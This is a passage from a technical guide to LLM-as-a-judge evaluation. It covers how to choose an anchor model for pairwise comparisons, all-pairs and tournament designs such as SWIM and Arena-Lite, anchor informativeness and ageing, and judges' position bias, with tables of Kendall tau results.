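A ranking can therefore put every model in the wrong position and still have a tau of 0.90. Readers can trust most single-anchor rankings to show whether a model is near the top or bottom of the leaderboard, but claims about exact position, such as "our model is now fourth", are much weaker.

The average tau was similar for the other judges. The table also compares both designs with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena.

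| Judge | One anchor with all pairs (mean tau) | One anchor with human ranking (mean tau) | All pairs with human ranking (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.90 | 0.480 | 0.495 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.88 | 0.510 | 0.514 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.87 | 0.413 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3 235B A22B | 0.90 | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.90 | 0.343 | 0.333 |

The figures in the first column are slightly inflated, because each anchor's judgements also make up one-eleventh of the all-pairs data. The other two columns matter more when deciding whether to compare every pair. Doing so took eleven times as many judgements and raised agreement with people by at most 0.015 over the average anchor, and with Qwen3 8B agreement fell. The extra judgements mainly help measure the judge's own preferences more exactly, but the judge's disagreement with people is a much larger source of error.

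However, these figures are averages over good and bad anchors. With o3, the strongest of the 22 models, as the anchor, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the human ranking fell to 0.324. An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing every pair or by choosing a better anchor.

### Comparing all pairs

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This spreads each model's record over 19 opponents, so one opponent's peculiarities have little weight, though it does not make the judge transitive. They compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's, and did the same with the ranking from AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4-Turbo as its fixed anchor. They also repeated the test with length control, Dubois and colleagues' statistical correction for judges' preference for longer answers. The table gives each Kendall correlation and the number of reversed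 pairs, out of 190, that it implies.

| | One anchor (AlpacaEval) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Without length control | 63.2% (35 reversed) | 68.4% (30 reversed) |
| With length control | 82.1% (17 reversed) | 86.3% (13 reversed) |

With length control, comparing every pair instead of using one anchor corrects a net four model pairs out of 190, a small gain that could be partly due to chance. Controlling for length corrects 17 or 18 pairs and needs no further judgements, so an evaluator with a limited budget should do that first. The test used only one anchor, which ranked third among the 20 models by AlpacaEval's raw win rate. An anchor closer to the middle might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

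Comparing every pair also makes the ranking depend on which models take part if the judge's preferences don't fit a single scale. Adding five models that write in the same style gives that style more influence over every model's estimated strength, so two older models can swap places even though neither has written a new answer. With a fixed anchor and a fixed set of answers, adding models doesn't change the order of the existing ones.

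### Cheaper tournaments

Several designs try to keep the variety of opponents without paying for every match. Xu and colleagues propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM, which takes its name from the Swiss system in chess, where players meet opponents with similar records. It builds the ranking one model at a time:

1. Start the ranking with one randomly chosen model.
2. Pick a new model at random, compare it on every prompt with a random model from the ranking, and fit Bradley–Terry strengths to all the results so far.
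3. Among the ranked models that the new one has not yet met, find the one with the closest strength. Compare the two on every prompt and fit the strengths again.
4. Repeat step 3 until the new model has met log₂(s) opponents, rounded up, where s is the number of models already in the ranking. Then add it and return to step 2.

A new model joining 16 others is compared with four of them. If it easily beats the first, its estimated strength rises and its next opponent is stronger. After that, each opponent's estimated strength is close to the new model's, so their order is still in doubt. Ranking 22 models this way takes 75 pairings, instead of the 231 needed to compare every pair.

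In 2,000 random trials for each number of participating models, SWIM matched Chatbot Arena's ranking almost exactly as well as comparing every pair did, and both matched it better than AlpacaEval. These trials did not use length control. SWIM concentrates its comparisons on models of nearly equal strength, where judges contradict themselves most. It probably still ranks models well because, as Brocai and Becker found, mistakes in those comparisons do little harm to the ranking.

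*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter binary search. It first ranks six models by comparing every pair. To place each new model, it compares that model with the one in the middle of the list, moves to the upper or lower half depending on the result, and repeats until it reaches a position. It then compares the new model with its neighbours, for instance two on either side, and repeats this if the model moves. An early mistake can send a model into the wrong half, and the check against neighbours corrects this only gradually.

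Yin and colleagues' ranking of 66 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.974 with Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.935 for AlpacaEval. Spearman correlation compares the ranks themselves instead of counting pairs. The higher correlation can't be attributed to the search alone, because they also had every model judge the others and selected the prompts that gave the most typical rankings.

Such designs save little when there are few competitors. *DR-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research a topic on the web, runs a Swiss-style tournament with six agents and four rounds of three matches. That makes 12 matches, while comparing every pair would take 15. For larger pools, *Fewer Battles, More Gain* proposes an algorithm that chooses the most informative pairs as the results come in.

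A knockout tournament needs no more comparisons than an anchor. *Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) runs a separate knockout for each prompt. It places the models in a random bracket, the judge compares their answers two at a time, and the winner of each match advances. A rating model then combines the match results from all the prompts into one ranking. Every match eliminates one model, so 22 models need 21 matches per prompt, the same number as with an anchor. But both answers in each match come from models that the evaluator wants to rank, so a model plays 1.9 matches per prompt on average instead of one.

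In a knockout, a model that loses its first match plays only once on that prompt, while the winner plays four or five matches. The design therefore measures strong models more precisely than weak ones, which suits an evaluator looking for the best model but not one who wants a reliable ranking of the weakest models. A knockout can also eliminate a good answer early if it meets a better one, though random brackets even this out over hundreds of prompts. In *ArenaRL* (2026), which used tournaments to reward answers in training, a seeded knockout did nearly as well as comparing every pair, with average win rates of 32.5% and 32.9% respectively.

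The table compares the four designs for 22 models and 750 prompts, judging each pair in one order.

| Design | Judgements | Extra judgements for a 23rd model |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 15,750 | 750 |
| Knockout for each prompt | 15,750 | 16,500 if the evaluator draws new brackets |
| SWIM | 56,250 | 3,750 |
| All pairs | 173,250 | 16,500 |

### When to use an anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid anchors where they can, and they offer a short series of decisions for making the choice. If there is a natural baseline, the evaluator should use it as the anchor. For example, someone who has modified a training method mainly wants to know whether the new version beats the old one. The evaluator should then draw no conclusions about how the other models compare to each other.

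The variance calculation supports this advice. The difference between a candidate and the anchor has a variance of 4(M − 1)/B, the same as when every pair is compared. An anchor loses precision only when the evaluator uses it to compare two other models. Comparing a candidate with the anchor also does not depend on transitivity, because the judge sees both answers.

If there is no natural baseline and there are at most three models, the evaluator should compare every pair. Three models make three pairs, so this takes 3N judgements, the same number as comparing each model with an outside anchor.

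With four or more models, the next question is whether anyone needs a full ranking. Suppose a paper proposes a new method, a cheaper version and an improved version. Its readers want to know whether the new method beats the standard one, whether the improvement helps and how much quality the cheaper version loses. Three or four direct comparisons answer those questions, and the paper can report the win rates without a full ranking. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend an anchor, preferably a model of middling strength, only when a full ranking is necessary.

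The limit of three models is best read as the largest number for which comparing every pair costs no more than using an outside anchor. An evaluator may be able to afford all pairs for more models than that. Eight models make 28 pairs, which need 21,000 judgements on 750 prompts and cost about 420 dollars at two cents each. Using one of the eight as the anchor would cost 105 dollars. For a one-off comparison whose result matters, the extra 315 dollars is probably worth paying. A public leaderboard that adds new models every week has a stronger case for an anchor, or for SWIM if its operators can afford several opponents for each new model.

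## Choosing the anchor

The best available evidence suggests that the strongest model in the pool is close to the worst choice of anchor. Evaluators who need a full ranking and settle on one anchor often pick a strong model, which seems sensible because its answers contain few blunders and give the candidates something to aim at. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo, which was OpenAI's best model when the benchmark adopted it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran Arena-Hard with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models, as the fixed opponent.

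### Twenty-two anchors compared

That evidence comes from the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues on Arena-Hard's second version. Their 22 models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The five judges made over 850,000 comparisons covering every pair of models, so the researchers could test each model as the anchor by keeping only the comparisons that involved it.

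With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google. The ranking with this anchor had a Kendall's tau of 0.957 with the all-pairs ranking, so 5 of the 231 model pairs were in a different order. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the pool, with a tau of 0.818 and 21 pairs in a different order. Tau was low when the anchor ranked near the top or bottom of the pool and high when it ranked in between.

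The table shows how o3 did with each judge.

| Judge | Best anchor, tau with all pairs | o3, tau with all pairs | Average anchor, tau with human ranking | o3, tau with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.480 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.510 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.413 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B A22B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.415 | 0.295 |
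| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.343 | 0.257 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' summary of the best and worst anchors does not quite match their results for individual anchors. For DeepSeek-V3, the summary gives the lowest agreement with people as 0.371, but the individual result for o3 is 0.324. The figures here come from the individual results.

The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, which appears to be one of the weaker models in the pool, did badly as an anchor when Qwen3 235B was the judge (0.827) but better than average when GPT-OSS 120B was the judge (0.922).

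Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the experiment on AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. In this setup, weak models made worse anchors than strong ones.

| Anchor | Tau with all pairs | Pairs reversed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B | 0.964 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.927 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Yi 34B, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.891 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Guanaco 65B, GPT-4o | 0.818 | 5 |
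| GPT-4 Turbo (Preview) | 0.782 | 6 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.600 | 11 |

Falcon 40B, from 2023, was far behind most of the others. The second-worst anchor, GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), is almost certainly AlpacaEval's default. The benchmark uses the preview version that OpenAI released in November 2023, and its leaderboard lists the finished GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 separately. If so, all but one of the eleven models would have served at least as well as the default.

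### Why extreme anchors separate fewer models

An anchor can only help to rank two candidates on a prompt if they receive different verdicts against it. Suppose the judge gives only wins and losses, and k of M candidates beat the anchor. Each of the k winners then stands apart from each of the M − k losers, but the winners are level with one another, and so are the losers. The number of separated pairs is

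k(M − k)

Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and a prompt separates a pair when one candidate beats the anchor and the other doesn't. If one candidate beats the anchor, the prompt separates 1 × 9 = 9 pairs. If five do, it separates 5 × 5 = 25. If all ten do, perhaps because the anchor answered the wrong question, it separates none, so the ten judgements don't help rank the candidates. A very strong or very weak anchor produces many such lopsided results.

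A judge with five possible verdicts can separate more pairs. If n₁ to n₅ candidates receive each of the five verdicts, the number of separated pairs is

(M² − n₁² − n₂² − n₃² − n₄² − n₅²) / 2

With ten candidates and two for each verdict, the paired candidates receive different verdicts in (100 − 20) / 2 = 40 of the 45 pairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues average this share over all the prompts and call the result the anchor's informativeness.

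No real anchor comes near separating 40 of the 45 pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness ranged from 45.5% for o3 to 61.1% for o3 Mini, and the second-lowest value was 50.9%, for Llama 4 Maverick. If seven of ten candidates receive one verdict on a prompt and three receive another, the prompt separates 21 of 45 pairs, or 47%, which is close to o3's result. If six receive one verdict, three a second and one a third, it separates 27 pairs, or 60%, which is close to o3 Mini's.

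Anchors with higher informativeness generally produced rankings closer to the all-pairs ranking, but the measure is better for identifying bad anchors than for picking the best one. Gemma 3 27B gave the best ranking with DeepSeek-V3, even though 12 of the 22 models had higher informativeness. A high value also doesn't prove that the judge is good. A judge that picked one of the five verdicts at random would separate 80% of pairs, more than any of the 22 anchors did. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing anchors under the same judge.

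Lost comparisons also don't fully explain o3's poor results. Its informativeness is about three-quarters of o3 Mini's, so 750 prompts with o3 separate as many pairs as roughly 560 with o3 Mini. More prompts should make up for that loss, but o3's agreement with the human ranking stayed far below the average anchor's when Don-Yehiya and colleagues increased the sample from 50 prompts to 750. One possible reason is that the prompts on which other models beat o3 are unusual, for example because o3 misunderstood the request. The ranking would then depend on how the candidates handle those prompts, and a larger sample would not correct the distortion.

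### Small differences at the ends of the scale

Even when a lopsided comparison carries information, the win rate compresses it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the same difference in strength produces a smaller difference in win rate as win rates approach 0% or 100%.

Take two candidates whose strengths differ by 0.2. If the weaker one is exactly as strong as the anchor, it wins 50% of the time. The stronger one wins

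1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 55.0%

Now replace the anchor with a much weaker model, which the weaker candidate beats 95% of the time. That candidate's strength relative to the new anchor is ln(0.95 / 0.05), about 2.944, so the stronger one's is 3.144. Its win rate is

1 / (1 + e^(−3.144)) ≈ 95.9%

The difference has shrunk from 5 points to 0.9. Sampling error shrinks too, because a win rate near 95% varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%. With N prompts, the standard error of a win rate p is √(p(1 − p) / N). For 750 prompts, that is 1.8 points at a 50% win rate and 0.8 at 95%. The table's calculations assume that the two candidates' results are independent and that every verdict is a win or a loss.

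| Win rates of the two candidates | Difference | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the weaker candidate comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% and 55.0% | 5.0 points | 2.6 points | 3% |
| 95.0% and 95.9% | 0.9 points | 1.1 points | 21% |

With the weak anchor, the difference between the two candidates shrinks more than the error does, so an evaluator would need about 4,300 prompts to tell them apart as reliably as 750 prompts do with the evenly matched anchor. The calculation is symmetrical, so an anchor that beats both candidates about 95% of the time would require just as many prompts.

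### Extreme anchors in listening tests

Audio engineers also use the word "anchor", and they choose extreme anchors on purpose. In MUSHRA, a listening test defined in the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation BS.1534, a listener rates each of several processed versions of one recording from 0 to 100. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and one or two deliberately poor copies, which the standard calls anchors. The worse anchor has no frequencies above 3.5 kHz and sounds like a telephone line.

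In a listening test, the hidden original recording fixes the top of the scale and the poor copies fix the lower part. Without the poor copies, a listener who heard only excellent recordings might spread tiny differences over the whole scale, and scores from two laboratories would mean different things. A listener who marks down the hidden original probably isn't hearing the differences, and the experimenter can exclude that person's ratings.

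Extreme anchors do no harm in MUSHRA because listeners also rate every system directly, and those ratings determine the ranking. If listeners reported only whether each system sounded better than the muffled copy, nearly every system would win and the test could not rank them. An evaluator who borrows the idea for language models should therefore use very good and very bad answers to keep a pointwise scale consistent, and a middling answer as the fixed opponent in pairwise comparisons.

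### How far the finding holds

Judging an anchor by its agreement with the all-pairs ranking is slightly circular. That ranking pools each model's results against all the others, so an anchor that resembles the average opponent will tend to reproduce it. This favors a middling model even if the ranking it produces is no closer to the truth. The human votes from Chatbot Arena don't have this problem, and they confirm that o3 is a bad anchor. With o3 as the anchor, agreement with the human votes was between 0.09 and 0.21 lower than with the average anchor, depending on the judge.

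The votes are much less useful for choosing among the other anchors. With Qwen3 8B as the judge, o1 and o3 Mini tied for the best agreement with all pairs, at 0.965, but their agreement with people (0.333 and 0.352) was about average. Qwen3 235B had the best agreement with people but was among the worst for agreement with all pairs.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that choosing an anchor matters about as much as choosing a judge. The best and worst judges differed by 0.181 in their all-pairs agreement with people. For the four judges other than DeepSeek-V3, the best and worst anchors differed by 0.16 to 0.30. Much of that difference comes from one anchor, o3, and without it the differences fall to between 0.13 and 0.17. Even those figures overstate what an evaluator could expect to gain, because they depend on picking the best of 21 anchors after seeing the results. The comparison is stronger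 evidence for avoiding the strongest model as an anchor than for searching at length for the ideal one.

Agreement with people is also modest for every anchor. A tau of 0.48, the average with DeepSeek-V3, means that 74% of pairs are in the order people prefer, and o3's 0.324 means 66%. A better anchor improves agreement but doesn't correct the judge's own disagreement with people. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, try to correct the judge instead. "Anchored" in the title refers to human scores, not to a fixed opponent. Their method uses past comparisons by people and by judges to learn how strongly each judge responds to differences that people care about, and which features of an answer bias it. It then estimates the human score of a new model that only judges have evaluated. In their tests on Chatbot Arena data,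 its estimates had smaller errors than those of competing methods.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar problem with strong anchors in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, using human votes as their main yardstick. They tried each of 18 models as the anchor on the prompts of AlpacaEval and the first Arena-Hard. For most of the strong judges, the higher people rated the anchor, the less the resulting ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena. They did not describe an arch, in which agreement also drops for weak anchors, possibly because they chose models that ranked highly on Chatbot Arena and had none as weak as Falcon 40B.

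Gao and colleagues also show that a fairly strong anchor does not always produce a bad ranking. They compared the all-pairs ranking with one that used GPT-4-0314, one of the four highest-rated models in their pool, as the anchor. Both rankings used the Arena-Hard prompts, simple win-or-lose verdicts and a Bradley–Terry fit. The table gives each ranking's tau with Chatbot Arena.

| Judge | All pairs | GPT-4-0314 as anchor |
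|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.804 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.843 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.817 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.673 | 0.582 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.686 | 0.577 |

The two GPT-4-class judges lost little or nothing, while the last two lost about 0.1. These taus are much higher than those in the newer experiment, probably because the 18 models differed more in quality and were easier to rank. When Gao and colleagues looked only at pairs with similar human ratings, agreement fell sharply for almost every method.

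Don-Yehiya and colleagues define "middling" relative to the pool, so an evaluator who compares only leading models needs a stronger anchor than one who ranks everything on the market. On a broad leaderboard, Kendall's tau gives every pair of models the same weight, but readers usually care most about the top few places. An anchor in the middle of the whole pool may lose to all the leading models on nine prompts out of ten, and small differences between models are hardest to see when the results are that lopsided. An evaluator interested in the top of the table should pick an anchor somewhat below the leaders and accept a less accurate ranking at the bottom.

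### Length, style and family

Two equally strong anchors can still favour different candidates if the judge rewards length and one anchor writes shorter answers than the other. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues tested this effect by telling AlpacaEval's anchor model to be concise or verbose and comparing the results with its own standard answers. The expected win rate was 50%, but the model won 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose. Evaluators can correct for length statistically, but they have less to correct if the anchor's answers are about as long as a typical candidate's.

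How informative an anchor is also depends on the kind of task, since a model that is middling at mathematics may be among the weakest at fiction. For this reason, Arena-Hard's second version uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the anchor for its 500 difficult prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for its 250 creative-writing prompts.

Some judges may also favor answers from their own family of models. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude gave their own answers win rates about 10% and 25% higher than human raters did, though they thought the data too limited to be sure. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the anchor. If the judge added a fixed bonus to the anchor's strength, every candidate's win rate would fall but their order would stay the same. The order can change when only some candidates share the style the judge favors, because they get part of the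 bonus too.

The results of Don-Yehiya and colleagues allow a rough check, because two of their judges come from OpenAI and two from Alibaba's Qwen team. The table shows the average tau between the ranking each anchor produces and the judge's own all-pairs ranking.

| Anchors | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine OpenAI models | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.876 | 0.854 |
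| Five Qwen models | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| All 22 models | 0.904 | 0.902 | 0.873 | 0.884 |

OpenAI's models were better anchors when a Qwen model judged, and Qwen's did best when GPT-OSS 120B judged. This is weak evidence that judges favour models from their own family, which would place those models nearer the top of the ranking, where models make poor anchors. Under GPT-OSS 20B the two families did equally well, and under GPT-OSS 120B three OpenAI reasoning models (o3, o4 Mini and o3 Mini High) account for most of OpenAI's deficit. GPT-OSS 120B may rank those three highly because they are good. Choosing an anchor from a different family than the judge is still a reasonable precaution, since it takes no extra work.

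### How anchors age

An anchor that sits in the middle of today's models will be near the bottom of a later pool, because its answers stay the same while the candidates improve. AlpacaEval's first anchor, OpenAI's Davinci003, became too weak within months. On the original leaderboard, GPT-4 beat it on about 95% of prompts, and Meta's much weaker Llama 2 Chat 70B beat it on about 93%. After AlpacaEval switched to GPT-4 Turbo as the anchor, the same two models scored about 24% and 14%, so the gap between them grew from less than three points to about ten. The new anchor doesn't explain all of that growth, because AlpacaEval also changed the judge and began averaging probabilities at the same time.

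Arena-Hard went through the same cycle. Its first anchor, GPT-4-0314, dates from March 2023, and by autumn 2024 the leading models were beating it on about nine prompts in ten. The second version, released in April 2025, replaced it with o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the experiment with 22 models, o3-mini had the highest informativeness, so it was a good anchor for the models of that time. The 61% figure does not apply to a pool of models from late 2026, most of which would be far stronger than o3-mini.

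Human work also becomes a less useful anchor as models improve. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience produced the anchor work, and other experts from the same occupation compare it with a model's work without knowing which is which. At launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons, close to the ideal rate for separating models. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These figures count ties as wins, so they are higher than they would be if each tie counted as half a win.

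GDPval has a good reason to use human work as its anchor, since its main purpose is to find out how often models match professionals. For that purpose, it is informative to learn that a model wins most comparisons. But as models win more often, the human anchor becomes less useful for deciding which of two leading models is better. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, runs a version called GDPval-AA in which a judge compares the models' work with each other instead.

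Scores against a new anchor can't be compared directly with scores against the old one. An evaluator can convert the old scores approximately by entering the old anchor as a candidate against the new one. Suppose the old anchor wins 20% of these comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its strength relative to the new anchor is ln(0.2 / 0.8), about −1.386. A model that won 90% of its comparisons against the old anchor had a strength of ln(0.9 / 0.1), about 2.197, relative to that anchor. Its strength relative to the new anchor should be 2.197 − 1.386 = 0.811, which predicts a win rate of 69%. This prediction assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds across both anchors, so the evaluator should check it by rerunning a few of the old models against the new anchor.

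*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a way to replace the opponents regularly. Its setting is different because the tasks have checkable answers and the best older models all solve them. The paper tests whether differences between correct solutions can predict how models would do on harder tasks. To place the models released in one half-year, a judge compares their solutions with those of seven or eight models from the half-year before. Across 16 new models, the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model had the older models' average ability. The method sometimes failed when the technology changed abruptly. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so an evaluator who replaces the anchor may have to replace the judge too.

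### Using several anchors

Several anchors of different strengths can cover a wider range of candidates than a single anchor. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots, uses three anchors: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B Chat. At the time, these were a strong, a middling and a weak model, respectively. The judge compares each candidate with all three, and the benchmark averages the results.

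An extreme anchor is more useful in such a set than alone, because it separates pairs that the middling one leaves tied. For example, if a perfectly consistent judge compares ten candidates with each anchor, three might beat the strong anchor, five the middling one and seven the weak one. The middling anchor alone separates 25 of the 45 pairs. All three together divide the candidates into groups of three, two, two and three. Only the eight pairs within these groups remain tied, so the anchors separate 37 pairs.

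Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the benefit of extra anchors by starting with one random anchor and adding others one at a time, in 40 random orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average tau with the all-pairs ranking was 0.92 for a single anchor. As they added more, tau rose and varied less between sets of anchors. With all 22 it must reach 1, because the two rankings are then the same. Replacing a bad anchor can help more than adding others. Adding 21 anchors to a random one raises tau by 0.08, while replacing o3 with a random model raises it by 0.10.

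If the judge compares each candidate with every anchor on every prompt, three anchors also triple the number of judgements. Dividing the prompts between the anchors, for example 250 prompts each, keeps the total at one judgement per candidate per prompt, and every candidate still faces the same anchor on the same prompt. Results from Gao and colleagues favour this approach. When they held the number of judgements constant, rankings agreed better with people if the judge made few comparisons on many prompts than if it made many comparisons on few.

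### A pilot with ten prompts

Evaluators usually don't know in advance which model will be middling, and measuring informativeness on the full benchmark would defeat the purpose of using an anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore tested whether a small sample is enough. They drew 10 random prompts and between 3 and 22 random models, used only those to estimate the informativeness of all 22 possible anchors, and repeated this 30 times. The estimates had a correlation of at least 0.86 with the full results, and above 0.9 with eight or more models. The best and worst models were always among the three anchors with the lowest estimated informativeness.

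The pilot works as a filter. It estimated o3's informativeness at 42%, against 65% for both o3 Mini and GPT-4.5, a gap that ten prompts can show. It cannot tell an anchor at 59% from one at 61%, and the difference would hardly matter. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Use an existing leaderboard for similar tasks to find three or so possible anchors, leaving out the strongest and weakest models. Prefer models from a different family than the judge whose answers are of typical length.
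2. Draw ten prompts at random, from each category if the benchmark mixes very different tasks, and have the judge compare about eight candidates with each possible anchor.
3. For each anchor, count the pairs of candidates that received different verdicts, and divide by the number of pairs times the number of prompts. Drop any anchor that falls clearly below the others.
4. Run the full benchmark with one of those that remain, and publish its informativeness, exact model version and answers along with the ranking.

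With three possible anchors, eight candidates and one set of ten prompts, the pilot takes 3 × 8 × 10 = 240 judgements, or about five dollars at two cents each. The evaluator can then compare the nearly tied models at the top of a ranking against a second anchor. If two of them change places, the first ranking did not settle their order, and the evaluator can compare them directly with only one more judgement per prompt.

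## Placing the anchor and the candidate in the judge's prompt

An evaluator must decide whether the anchor's answer or the candidate's comes first in the judge's prompt. Many judges favour the answer in one position regardless of its content, which is called position bias. If the anchor is always in the favoured position, every candidate's win rate falls.

### What a fixed order does to the win rate

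Suppose a candidate would beat the anchor 52% of the time if order had no effect. Its log-odds of winning are ln(0.52 / 0.48), about 0.08. Now suppose the judge favours the first place by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. With the anchor first, the candidate's win rate is

1 / (1 + e^(0.5 − 0.08)) ≈ 39.7%

With the candidate first, the bias works in its favour:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 − 0.08)) ≈ 64.1%

The average of the two is 51.9%, almost the true figure.

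In the Bradley–Terry model, giving the anchor the favoured place has the same effect as adding 0.5 to its strength, or replacing it with an anchor that would beat the original 62% of the time. If every candidate has a single strength and faces the same bias, their order doesn't change. The shift can still matter when the anchor is already near the top of the pool, because it pushes the candidates' win rates further towards zero.

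The candidates' ranking can change when the bias differs between them, or when one has many close contests and another has few. The table shows three candidates, with the bias again favouring the answer placed first.

| Candidate | Bias | Win rate without bias | Anchor first | Candidate first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 52% chance on every prompt | 0.5 | 52.0% | 39.7% | 64.1% | 51.9% |
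| Uneven: 90% on half the prompts, 12% on the rest | 0.5 | 51.0% | 46.1% | 56.0% | 51.0% |
| Distinctive: 45% on every prompt | 0.1 | 45.0% | 42.5% | 47.5% | 45.0% |

The steady candidate is the best of the three but comes last when the anchor is always first. It loses 12 points because all its contests are close, and a bias of 0.5 changes more verdicts in close contests. The uneven candidate loses only 5 points from the same bias. The distinctive candidate ranks above the steady one because the judge's bias is weaker for its answers, perhaps because they look so different from the anchor's. Averaging the results from both orders restores the correct ranking here.

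### The first measurements

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested position bias on pairs of answers meant to be nearly equal. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. When the order changed the verdict, all three mostly favoured the first answer. Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so part of its preference was for the label "Assistant A" rather than the first position.

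Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* how much the order of the answers could change a model's win rate. They compared Vicuna-13B with two other chatbots on 80 questions, using a prompt that told the judge not to let the order affect its verdict.

| Judge | Opponent | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Conflicting verdicts |
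|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

If every question Vicuna didn't win counts as a loss, GPT-4's first row implies a bias of about 0.6 towards the answer shown first. ChatGPT favoured the answer shown second, although GPT-3.5, the model behind it, favoured the first in Zheng and colleagues' test. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the prompt and the answers as well as the judge.

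GPT-4's verdicts conflicted most often when its scores for the two answers were within one point of each other. A constant bias would also produce that pattern, so it does not prove that the bias grows as answers get closer. The comparison with Alpaca is slightly better evidence that it does, because a constant bias of 0.6 would have separated Vicuna's two win rates by about nine percentage points, or seven questions, but they were identical. Still, eighty questions are too few to be sure.

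### Newer judges

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and had twelve judges compare each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each criterion, the judge chose the first answer, the second or a tie. The researchers then reversed the order and asked again. On average, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. The table shows results for six of the judges.

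| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | First place wins both times | Second place wins both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.1% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Mean of all twelve | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% |

The remaining verdicts, 16% on average, changed between a tie and a win. Qwen3-32B has no overall bias towards either position, yet almost a third of its verdicts changed. Some of these changes are unrelated to position, because a judge's verdict can vary even on the same prompt and the researchers ran each judge only once per order.

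The bias was also three times as strong for relevance as for naturalness, and stronger in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French. The language subsets differ in how many tasks they contain and which models wrote the answers, so language alone may not explain the differences between them. Still, a benchmark that mixes such tasks can't rely on one correction for all of them.

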